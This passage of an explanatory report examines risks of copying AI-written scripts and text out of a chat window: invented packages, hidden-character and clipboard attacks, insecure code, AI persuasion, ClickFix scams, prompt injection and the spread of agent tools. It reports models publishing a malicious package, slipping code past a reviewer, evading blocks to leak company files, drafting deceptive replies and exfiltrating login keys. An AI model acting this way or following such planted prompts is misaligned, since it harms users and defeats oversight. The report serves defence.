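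Small models, which people often choose for an offline machine, can invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its package names. Within each model family, the rate was 16 to 21 percentage points lower for larger versions. An air-gapped machine can't install anything directly from PyPI, but its owner may type the invented name into a connected computer to fetch the package.

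Checking that a package exists does not solve the problem, because the check passes even if an attacker registered the name, and if nobody has registered it, the installation fails anyway. It is better to find the name in the official documentation of the project the user wants and to look at how long the package has existed.

Guessing the package name from an import line is also unsafe, because the two names can differ even when the code is correct. For example, "import yaml" needs a package called PyYAML. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions because they came from correct import lines of this kind.

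### Characters and clipboards that mislead

A script's characters can also appear on screen in a different order from the one the computer reads. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that change the direction of text so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear in an English sentence. If the letters a, b and c sit between two of these characters, the screen can show "c b a". Many editors reorder the text this way when they display code, but the software that runs the code reads the stored order.

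Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Trojan Source*, used this to write programs that look sensible on screen but do something else. In one Python example, a function seems to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. The word "return" appears to be part of an explanatory note, but Python executes it, so the function ends before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100. They produced working examples in 12 languages.

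They also used look-alike letters. A Latin H and the Cyrillic letter Н are different characters, so a program can contain two functions whose names both look like "sayHello". Of the tools they tested on this trick, only the Rust compiler clearly warned about look-alikes.

The direction characters survive copy and paste in most browsers, editors and operating systems. Retyping the script would remove them, but hardly anyone does that. Approval prompts have the same weakness. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that someone who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one displayed.

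A chat model has no obvious reason to put such characters in a script on its own, but it could repeat them from a web page or from code the user pasted in for editing. Models sometimes produce curly quotation marks or unusual spaces by accident, and these usually cause an error message rather than silently changing what the program does. Many compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added warnings after Boucher and Anderson alerted their makers, so pasting the script into an up-to-date code editor is a reasonable first check.

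The clipboard can also hold different text from what the screen shows. A "copy" button runs code in the web page that can put any text on the clipboard. The page can also change what ends up on the clipboard when the user selects text and copies it with the keyboard. On a large provider's own site, this would require a dishonest or compromised provider, or a malicious browser extension that can alter pages. Malware on the computer can also swap the clipboard's contents, and thieves have used it to replace cryptocurrency addresses. Such tampering is probably rare for code copied from a chat window, but there seem to be no good figures on it.

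Pasting into a plain text editor and reading the script there, instead of in the browser, deals with most of this. Pasting straight into a terminal is riskier, because some terminals treat a line break in the pasted text as a press of Enter and run the command before she has seen it. (Scams that ask people to paste a command don't need any of these tricks, since the victim pastes exactly what she sees.)

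### Working code that is unsafe later

Code can do exactly what its user wanted and still leave an opening for someone else. For example, a program might write each incoming message to a log file unchanged. That is harmless if only the program's owner can send messages, but the same code would let a stranger who can send them forge a log entry by including a line break, perhaps to hide a break-in.

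*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write code like this. It covers 380,800 programs that 32 models wrote for 119 short tasks that involve security without mentioning it. One test checked whether each program did its job, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. Nearly every model handled the log file badly.

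Other measurements give much higher rates, partly because they count different things. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to add 186 features to real projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews several such tests, including BaxBench, which attacks complete web applications. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification to look for flaws in each model's answers to 500 prompts. Veracode, which published the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), sells code-security products and so has an interest in high numbers.

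| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Programs that work but fail the security test, out of all programs from the newest large models | 13% to 28% |
| BaxBench, in *Beyond Passing Tests* | Correct web applications that an attack broke | About half |
| Zhao and colleagues | Working features that had a vulnerability, from the best agent of 2025 | 79% |
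| *Broken by Default* | Vulnerable answers out of all answers, from seven models | 48% to 62% |
| Veracode | Security tasks that the best of 11 new models failed | 32% |

These figures come from tests that choose tasks where security is easy to get wrong, so they don't give the chance that a script from a chat window is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues used only features that human programmers had once written insecurely. The rate would surely be much lower for a script that someone uses to rename their own photographs, because no stranger controls its input. That changes if they later put the same code behind a web page where relatives upload pictures.

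The evidence on whether newer models write more secure code is mixed. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) argues that progress has stalled, because the average pass rate on its security tests has stayed at about 56% over four rounds. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest models in every family wrote more working, secure code than the family's first models did. Their result seems more informative because they compared models from the same families on the same tasks, while an average over a changing set of models can stay flat even as the best ones improve. But the progress they found was uneven. The share of programs by OpenAI's models that worked but were insecure fell from about 31% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model can also bring back a weakness that an older one had avoided.

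The choice of library can matter more than the choice of model. In tasks that checked a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python ones. The Python library will not check a signature unless the programmer specifies which method to accept, so the model almost always wrote that line. A beginner would probably benefit more from asking for a well-known library with safe defaults than from trying to spot the missing line.

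### Accident, outside attack and intent by the model

The evidence is strongest for accidents. Several teams have measured invented packages and insecure code in hundreds of thousands of samples, and these errors can be explained without assuming a motive. The overwritten bank statement is the same sort of mistake. A model can often catch its own errors. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular package names were real, three were right more than 75% of the time.

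Outside attacks on packages are also well documented, and the LiteLLM case shows their scale, but they would have harmed even a programmer who had never used a language model. There is much less evidence that attackers exploit the mistakes models make, with only one confirmed malicious registration among the 2,282 names. Boucher and Anderson proved that the hidden-character attack works, but not that it is common in code from a chat.

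The model's intent is the hardest to judge. In the July case, Claude Mythos 5 certainly wrote malicious code on purpose, since its task was to break into a company. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model understood that its victims were real. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

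Anthropic then reran parts of the session with changes. Hints that the target was real made little difference to what the model did. When the model was told plainly that the target was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic called the model's behaviour reckless, but found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and the company had already revised its account once. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

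The case therefore shows that a model can write and spread a harmful package when its task calls for an attack, but not that a model would hide something in a script for a person who asked it to tidy a folder. The incident at AISI is closer to that situation, because the agent tried to get malicious code past a human reader, the maintainer of an open-source project. But that agent was also working on a hacking exercise, and in both cases the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

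Which checks are worth making depends on the cause of the hidden effect. Asking the model to review its own script helps catch accidents. It does little about a package that an attacker altered after the model's training ended, and it would be a weak test of a deceptive model. Limiting what the script can access works the same way whatever the cause.

### What each defence leaves uncovered

The most broadly useful defence is to run a script for the first time in a sandbox without a network. The user gives the script a copy of the folder, lets it run and compares the result with the original. In the sandbox, the script can't send anything out or damage the real files. If it needs packages, the user has to download them first, and some packages run code even while the installer prepares them. That step, where the security company's scanner failed, also belongs in a sandbox, one with a network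 but no credentials.

A clean first run is also weak evidence that later runs will be safe. Malware can wait a week, or do nothing when it finds no network connection. Insecure defaults won't show up either, because nobody is attacking the program yet.

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. PyPI's report estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version, which for two and a half hours was the malicious one. A lock file also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of each package's contents, so that the installer rejects an altered copy. This protects a project that already has a good version, but it doesn't help someone installing a package for the first time, because a malicious file matches its own hash. Old pins also keep old security flaws until somebody updates them.

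For a person who pastes occasional scripts, a cooldown is easier to use. One setting makes the installer ignore anything published in the last three days, for example, which would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so she needs a way to override it. It does little against package names the model invents, because an attacker can register one months before anyone tries to install it.

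Scanning for unusual characters is quick. For a script in English, the simplest rule is to flag everything except the 95 printable ASCII characters, tabs and line breaks. This finds direction characters, invisible spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes. It also flags accented names and emoji, so a user who works in French or Hindi would soon ignore it. Scanning only for direction characters gives fewer false alarms but misses the look-alikes. Neither scan detects a capital I in place of a small l, since both are ASCII characters, and neither checks what the code does.

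A separate account with few permissions keeps a script away from the user's saved logins and private documents. It can't protect the files the script is supposed to work on, because the account needs access to them. Most such accounts can also use the network, so a script allowed to read the user's photographs can also upload them. A backup can restore files that a script has changed or deleted, but it can't retrieve data the script has sent.

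These defences take little effort for a script like the one that tidies Downloads. A trial in the sandbox could have revealed that the script overwrites files, but only if the user had run it twice and added a second statement.pdf to the folder between runs. Otherwise, the user could have restored January's statement from a backup that still held it.

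## How the person who carries the text can be the weak point

A chat-only model can affect things outside the window only through a person, so anything that influences that person also changes what the model can bring about. Even an alert and skilled user may run something harmful because the model argued for it or because a stranger tricked her. She also chooses what to paste into the window, and some users intend harm themselves.

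### The AI-box game

The best-known test of whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, started it in 2002 to answer people who said they would simply refuse to release a confined system. One person plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out, and they talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, and both gatekeepers let it out, even though he had promised them $10 and $20 if they didn't.

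Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules after the second game:

- The AI's player may lie, plead or threaten within the story, but may not offer real money or threaten real harm.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts as a win for the AI.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

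The last rule is meant to keep readers from seeing the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them. It also keeps anyone else from examining the argument. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky played five games and Justin Corwin played 26. Each won often but not always, and the text of Yudkowsky's games remains unpublished. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a later player, Tuxedage, reported one win in each role and said escaping was much easier than most people assume.

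These results are weak evidence about real confinement, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded by an argument, grew bored or gave in to make people take the danger seriously. Releasing a pretend AI also costs the gatekeeper only ten or twenty dollars. The AI's player decides the outcome of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, so the gatekeeper can't catch a lie by checking. On the other hand, a human player is no cleverer than the gatekeeper, and a far more capable system might do better.

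Under the rules of the AI-box experiment, the AI's player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint that would in reality free the AI. This excluded case is the most relevant one for someone who copies text out of a chat window. A user who pastes a script she doesn't understand has accepted something similar, without the model having to persuade her of anything.

### How far a conversation shifts opinions

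Researchers have since measured persuasion by real models, mostly on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, a 41% larger effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

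Models can also beat people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to a model or to a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

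The gap closed when the researchers slowed the model to human typing speed and cut its replies from nearly 300 words in the first experiment to about 50. The model's effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, which left it tied with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models persuade by supplying more information faster. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. A user who fears manipulation on some question can probably get some protection by asking for short answers, which is a much weaker form of Armstrong and O'Rourke's cap on an oracle's messages.

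Language models can persuade people to take some actions, as well as to change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which models urged UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. People who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second than people who had discussed a neutral topic. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, so a study of opinions alone is a poor guide to what people will do.

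All these participants were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chat service, paid 3,160 people to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

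The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The quiet version did so little partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of that group had been in a conversation where it did. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and 40% still never encountered the subject. That is reassuring about politics but much less so about code, because someone who asks for a script has already raised the subject, and a model that was going to add a harmful line could do so immediately.

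A change of opinion is also not necessarily harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared opinion changes among 4,088 Americans who discussed policy with models to those in deliberative polls, where citizens debate an issue after receiving balanced information. The changes were similar, which suggests that good information would have produced some of the models' influence. Unlike the polls, the conversations with models did not reduce the divide between the parties.

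Warnings seem to help somewhat. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some people were shown a general warning before the model tried to change their minds. One experiment also had a third group that was told about that model's particular motives. A chat user can read a general warning at any time, but she will rarely have anyone to tell her a particular model's motives.

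### From opinions to commands

None of these experiments tried to get anyone to run code, so we can't use their results to estimate how likely someone would be to do it. A person might sign a petition she half agrees with and still refuse to run a strange command on her own laptop. But a user who asked for a script already wants to run it, so she only has to trust the model.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, came closer to testing that trust. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a Windows computer with advice from a chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the screen lock. The advice was meant to be good for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing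 a password of three or four characters.

Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. People more often rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, which they knew something about, than the advice on antivirus software. Several followed the chatbot's advice without believing it. One, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

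That participant's answer probably describes many chat users, who ask because they don't know and then have nothing to compare the reply with. But the study had only 15 participants, and its conditions made compliance easy. The computer belonged to the study, so a bad setting put nothing of theirs at risk, and they couldn't look anything up online. The study also had no comparison group working without a chatbot, and some people in such a group might have chosen a weak password on their own. Someone at home could search for a second opinion, and should do so whenever a reply contains an instruction to switch off a protection. That instruction is a useful warning sign, because few ordinary tasks require it.

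A model that can't act directly may still try to influence a person who can, for reasons of its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which a model believed that its employer was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told the model to drop the matter, and the software blocked its attempts to write to outsiders. The model then gave a hesitant employee evidence, laid out her options and helped her word a message that disclosed internal information.

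Another model played the employee in that simulation, so no human was persuaded. The employee had also approached the assistant herself several times, and it warned her about the risk to her job. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures and have no reliable measure of how often this one occurs, though they saw similar behaviour in some runs with other models. The simulated assistant could read the company's files and message staff unprompted, which a chat-only model can't do. But a chat-only model can still try to steer a user who pastes in a dispute at work and asks for advice.

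### Scams that ask people to paste a command

Often the easiest way for criminals to get past a computer's defences is to have its owner run the command for them. Security specialists call this technique ClickFix. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, it dates from early 2024 and typically uses a fake version of the tests websites use to tell humans from bots. The page tells the visitor to prove she is human by copying a line of text and running it, and the line installs software that steals her passwords. Some recent attacks in Australia used the hacked websites of legitimate businesses.

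Switzerland reported a rise in such cases in February 2026. NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), a notice from the country's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the method gets around technical protections because victims in effect authorise the infection themselves. Hand copying helps the attacker here because the instruction comes from the computer's rightful user, so the computer has little basis for blocking it.

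Chatbots make these scams more convincing because many chat services let users publish conversations on the provider's own site. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide, then removed the parts of the conversation that would have exposed them. Readers who followed the guide pasted a one-line command into their Mac's terminal, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

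In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* reported a similar guide on a genuine claude.ai address, which the attackers promoted with a paid Google advertisement. People are usually advised to check the address to avoid fake websites, but here that check would have reassured the victim. A month later, *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) described attackers who used custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions. These posed as legitimate products and got people to run commands in PowerShell, a Windows tool for typed commands.

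In a shared conversation or a custom version, the person may see what looks like ordinary chat output. But unlike in her own conversation, where the model answered a request she typed, a stranger chose the instructions and perhaps the exact words of the reply.

The NCSC recommends teaching staff that a website would never legitimately ask them to enter system commands. That rule would stop most of these attacks, but it is hard to follow for people who paste commands from a chat website every day, and many legitimate software projects also publish commands to paste. Regularly copying scripts from a chat window may therefore make people easier to fool, though nobody seems to have measured this. A more practical rule for these users is to paste commands only from conversations they started themselves in the provider's standard chat, and to get installation instructions from the software maker's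 own site.

Software can catch some of what people miss. The NCSC suggests that companies restrict PowerShell scripts for staff who don't need them, and iTnews' *'ClickFix' attack tricks users into hacking themselves, ACSC warns* reports that Apple and other vendors are building in ways to detect dangerous commands. A warning at the moment of pasting comes at a useful time because the victim may have no other reason to stop. But as with other approval prompts, people may start to ignore it if it appears too often.

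### Planted instructions and borrowed prompts

An outsider can also reach the user through text that the user gives to the model. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Of those who used them at work, 39% entered text, documents or images that they had not created. Most of that material is surely harmless, but any of it could contain a prompt injection, perhaps in white letters on a white page.

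In a chat without tools, planted instructions can change only the reply, but they could still make the model omit a damaging clause from a contract summary, recommend a particular package or add a line to a script. They could also make it produce a link containing details from the conversation, which would reach the attacker's server if the user clicked it. Each of these attacks requires the user to believe, run or click something, and the instructions don't carry over if she ignores the reply and starts a new chat.

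Sometimes the user pastes the attacker's instructions as her own request. Anthropic tested this on its own staff in a controlled exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt, as if asking a colleague for a small favour, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud login keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the model sent the keys 24 times.

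The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably the model obeyed one prompt. It doesn't show how many employees would fall for the email, since Anthropic describes only one who did. Anthropic explains that the model's internal defences depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the instructions did come from the user. It concludes that the only reliable protection is to keep the keys out of the agent's reach and block the connection to the outside address.

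The same prompt would meet more obstacles in a chat without tools:

| Step in the attack | Coding agent on the employee's computer | Chat without tools |
|---|---|---|
| The employee pastes the prompt | The agent starts work | The model writes a reply |
| Reading the login keys | The agent opens the file | The model can't open it, but can write a command that does |
| Sending them out | The agent contacts the outside address | Nothing leaves for that address unless the employee runs the command |
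| Chance to notice | Before pasting, or at any approval prompt | Before pasting, and again when the command appears in the reply |

If the model's reply included a request for the file's contents and the employee pasted them in, the keys would go to the chat provider rather than the attacker, which is bad but much less serious. The main benefit is the second chance to notice the malicious command, but this depends on the employee reading it. Someone who has agreed to run a colleague's prompt without reading it might well run the result unread too. She may even trust the command more than one in an email, because it comes from a chatbot she uses every day.

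After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal discussion channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that channel. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A chat model without tools reads only what someone gives it, so a dangerous prompt in a shared channel cannot affect it until a person copies it into the chat.

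### Confidential text that users paste in

Hand copying limits what comes out of the chat window but not what the user puts into it. A user who would never let an agent search her employer's files may paste one of them into an online chat to get a summary. The text is then on the provider's servers, where staff or an intruder might read it or a court might order its disclosure. The provider may also train later models on it unless the user has opted out.

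Many published figures on how often workers enter sensitive information into chatbots come from companies that sell software to prevent it. Grosse, an independent researcher, and Ebert, of a Swiss university, asked about it in the same survey. Of the people who used chatbots at work, 29% said they never entered sensitive information, 22% said they always removed it first, and 49% said they removed it only sometimes, rarely or never. More than 92% said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers at work.

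Over half of all the users did not know that providers could train models on what they typed, and about three quarters weren't sure whether they could opt out. The answers date from June and July 2024, when fewer people used chatbots and the products did less, so people probably paste in more confidential text now. People also tend to underreport behaviour they think looks careless, and some don't recognise sensitive information when they type it. Grosse and Ebert point out that a person who asks what to do about her depression has disclosed a medical condition.

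A chatbot can also draw out such information. In *Power of Words* (2025), researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions to steer conversations towards personal details. It obtained at least some in 97.3% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for a simpler covert version. When it targeted particular kinds of information, it sometimes obtained details that services use to check a person's identity. A mainstream provider has little reason to do this on purpose, but a stranger who makes a custom chatbot might.

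Repeated attempts to fix a script also encourage disclosure, though less obviously. The user pastes in error messages, log files and settings until the script works, and any of these may include a password or a customer's name. An agent would send much of the same material to its provider without her seeing it. When she copies by hand, she can at least see and edit the text first.

She can often get the same help without sharing the real data. To fix a formula in a spreadsheet of customers, the model needs only the column headings and two or three invented rows. She can use a word processor to replace every name in a letter before pasting it and restore the names afterwards, although a reader who knows the case might still recognise it. If the substance is secret, as with a lawyer's notes on a client, removing names is not enough, and she needs an offline model or a provider whose contract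 covers such material.

### A user who intends harm

All the cases so far assume the person wants to avoid harm. If she wants to cause harm, she will run the script once she understands that it is destructive. Hand copying still slows her down when a task needs thousands of quick steps, but it makes little difference when she needs only a good explanation or a well-written message.

Fraud is an example of the second kind. Lynch and colleagues also simulated a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, drafted a friendly reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment. The founder could have got the same reply from a chat window by pasting in the investor's question. In another run, the model recognised the problem and refused to send a misleading notice, so it did not refuse consistently.

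Hand copying limits the scale of such deception. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, models using only text raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. A swindler with a similarly persuasive model could keep up a few conversations at once by copying messages between windows, but not ten thousand, though a few would be enough for a fraud aimed at one wealthy victim.

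Biology is where people worry most about a single user with good instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

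This is a good test of the arrangement, because people had to carry out by hand everything the models suggested. But the result is less reassuring than it looks. Those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial this small would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. The trial also tested only novices, while a trained biologist might need help with just one step and be able to tell whether the answer was right.

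If the user is willing, the remaining safeguards are the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring and the difficulty of the task. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, just over a quarter of users had tried at least once to get around a chatbot's refusal. Their reasons were entertainment, curiosity about its limits and a wish for specific information, each cited about equally often. Such an attempt is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a provider that treated every one as a threat would mostly be investigating curious people.

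When a model runs offline, nobody outside, including the provider, can see the requests or close the account. That isolation protects a law firm's files, but it would hide a criminal's questions equally well. A person who holds the model's weights can also retrain it to refuse less.

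## How a chat window gains tools and access

Chat-only use keeps a person between a model's text and its effects, but only while people are willing to pass the text along by hand. A decade before ChatGPT existed, writers on advanced AI were arguing about how long people would keep doing this.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that feared AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the group had overlooked a safer design called "tool AI". The model for it was Google Maps, which scores several routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Such a program works in two steps:

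1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, using a fixed set of data.
2. Explain the result to a person.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps and leave out the second. The resulting tool would differ from the usual idea of an oracle, which is a system with its own goals that people keep in a box. A tool would have no goals, and so no reason to trick its reader.

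Some people objected that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply the Institute's theories of safe goals either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. But Karnofsky also expected people to relax control over steps that looked harmless. For example, they might let a tool collect some data without human review "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended".

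The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied later in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its first argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If the human step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed.

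The share of time saved by removing the human check also grows as models improve. If a model works for nine minutes and a person then spends one minute checking the result, removing the check saves 10% of the time. If a better model needs only one minute, removing the check saves half.

In Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

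The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem, and it can learn from the results of its actions. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should at least match the best tool. That reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage will be or whether it justifies the risk.

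Gwern also argues that Karnofsky's own example, route-planning software, counts against him. The software executes nothing, but it changes traffic because drivers follow its directions, and they regularly accuse it of making some areas worse. Similarly, a chat model can rename photographs through the person who pastes its script.

Karnofsky was right about how general-purpose AI would begin. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it could discuss almost anything, but it could only reply. The two steps also proved separable, since the same model can work in a chat window or as an agent. But that separation made agents easy to build, because developers only had to add fairly ordinary software around a finished model. Chat models also differ from Karnofsky's tool, which would have shown its options and their scores, because a chat model's explanation of an answer may not match how the model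 produced it.

Events fit Gwern's economic argument better, at least for programming, where copying by hand wastes the most time. The argument is weaker for tasks with nothing to execute. Someone who wants help understanding a letter, for example, gains little from an agent. The second argument also has some support, since Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics but not on a benchmark without external tools. Neither writer gave much attention to convenience, which seems to have driven ordinary users.

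### Which human steps disappeared

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published on 23 March 2023, explains that language models on their own could only "emit text", and that "another process" had to follow any instructions in the text. Until then, ChatGPT users had done this themselves. OpenAI now offered a small group of users a web browser, a code interpreter and plugins from other companies.

OpenAI restricted all three. The browser could make only GET requests, which ask a server for a page. A GET request can still leak information, because the address can contain text from the conversation. OpenAI left out form submission and other transactions because they carried more risk. The code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox without internet access, which OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". The model could now run a script, read the error and fix the script without anyone pasting the error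 back, but only on a temporary machine with the files the user had uploaded.

The first plugins connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier. Users enabled the plugins they wanted, and the model decided when to call them. OpenAI's testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received.

Few people seem to have wanted plugins at first. In June 2023 Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had found no outside plugin worth keeping. OpenAI retired plugins in 2024. Anthropic revived the idea that November with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors that OpenAI later adopted.

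The table gives an early example of each change and leaves out similar products from other companies.

| Change | Example | What the user no longer had to do | What the model could newly reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Find a page and paste it in | Current web pages, including any instructions planted in them |
| Hosted code execution | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Run a script and paste back the result | A temporary machine with her uploaded files |
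| Plugins | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Carry a suggestion to another company's site | Travel, shopping and office services |
| Memory | ChatGPT, February 2024 | Explain her situation again in each new chat | Details from earlier conversations |
| Standard connectors | MCP, November 2024 | Find a document or message and paste it in | Shared drives, work chats and databases |
| Editing of local files | Claude's desktop app with a file connector, late 2024 | Save the reply in the right file | Folders she chose on her own computer |
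| Coding agents | Claude Code, February 2025 | Carry each command to the terminal | Her project, the command line and often her saved logins |

Memory can make an attack last beyond one chat, even though it doesn't let the model act. Anthropic warns that if planted instructions get into an agent's memory or a project's notes, the agent loads them again each time it starts.

Coding agents changed more than the earlier steps did, because they work in the user's own account. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off as feeling like "a completely different product". The agent got a new text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further prompts, while Willison had breakfast and worked on other things. This was one of three projects he completed in 48 hours, none of them a priority. Agents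 therefore speed up work that people would otherwise have copied by hand, and also take on work that nobody would have bothered with.

In the same talk, Willison argued that nobody should use this mode outside a sandbox, because of prompt injection. The danger is greatest when a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

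A user can assemble the full combination without ever deciding to. She might turn on browsing in March to get current prices, then connect her mailbox in June to find an invoice. Each choice is reasonable, but together they give the model strangers' text, her private mail and at least a narrow way to send information out. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, which the permission prompt for that tool is unlikely to list.

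### How permission widens afterwards

Permissions can also widen without any new tools, most simply through an "always allow" button. Willison shows a dialog in Claude Code that has options to allow a connection to a website once, every time or not at all. A user who picks "every time" while the agent is reading a public page also approves connections it may make next month, when its working folder contains her tax records.

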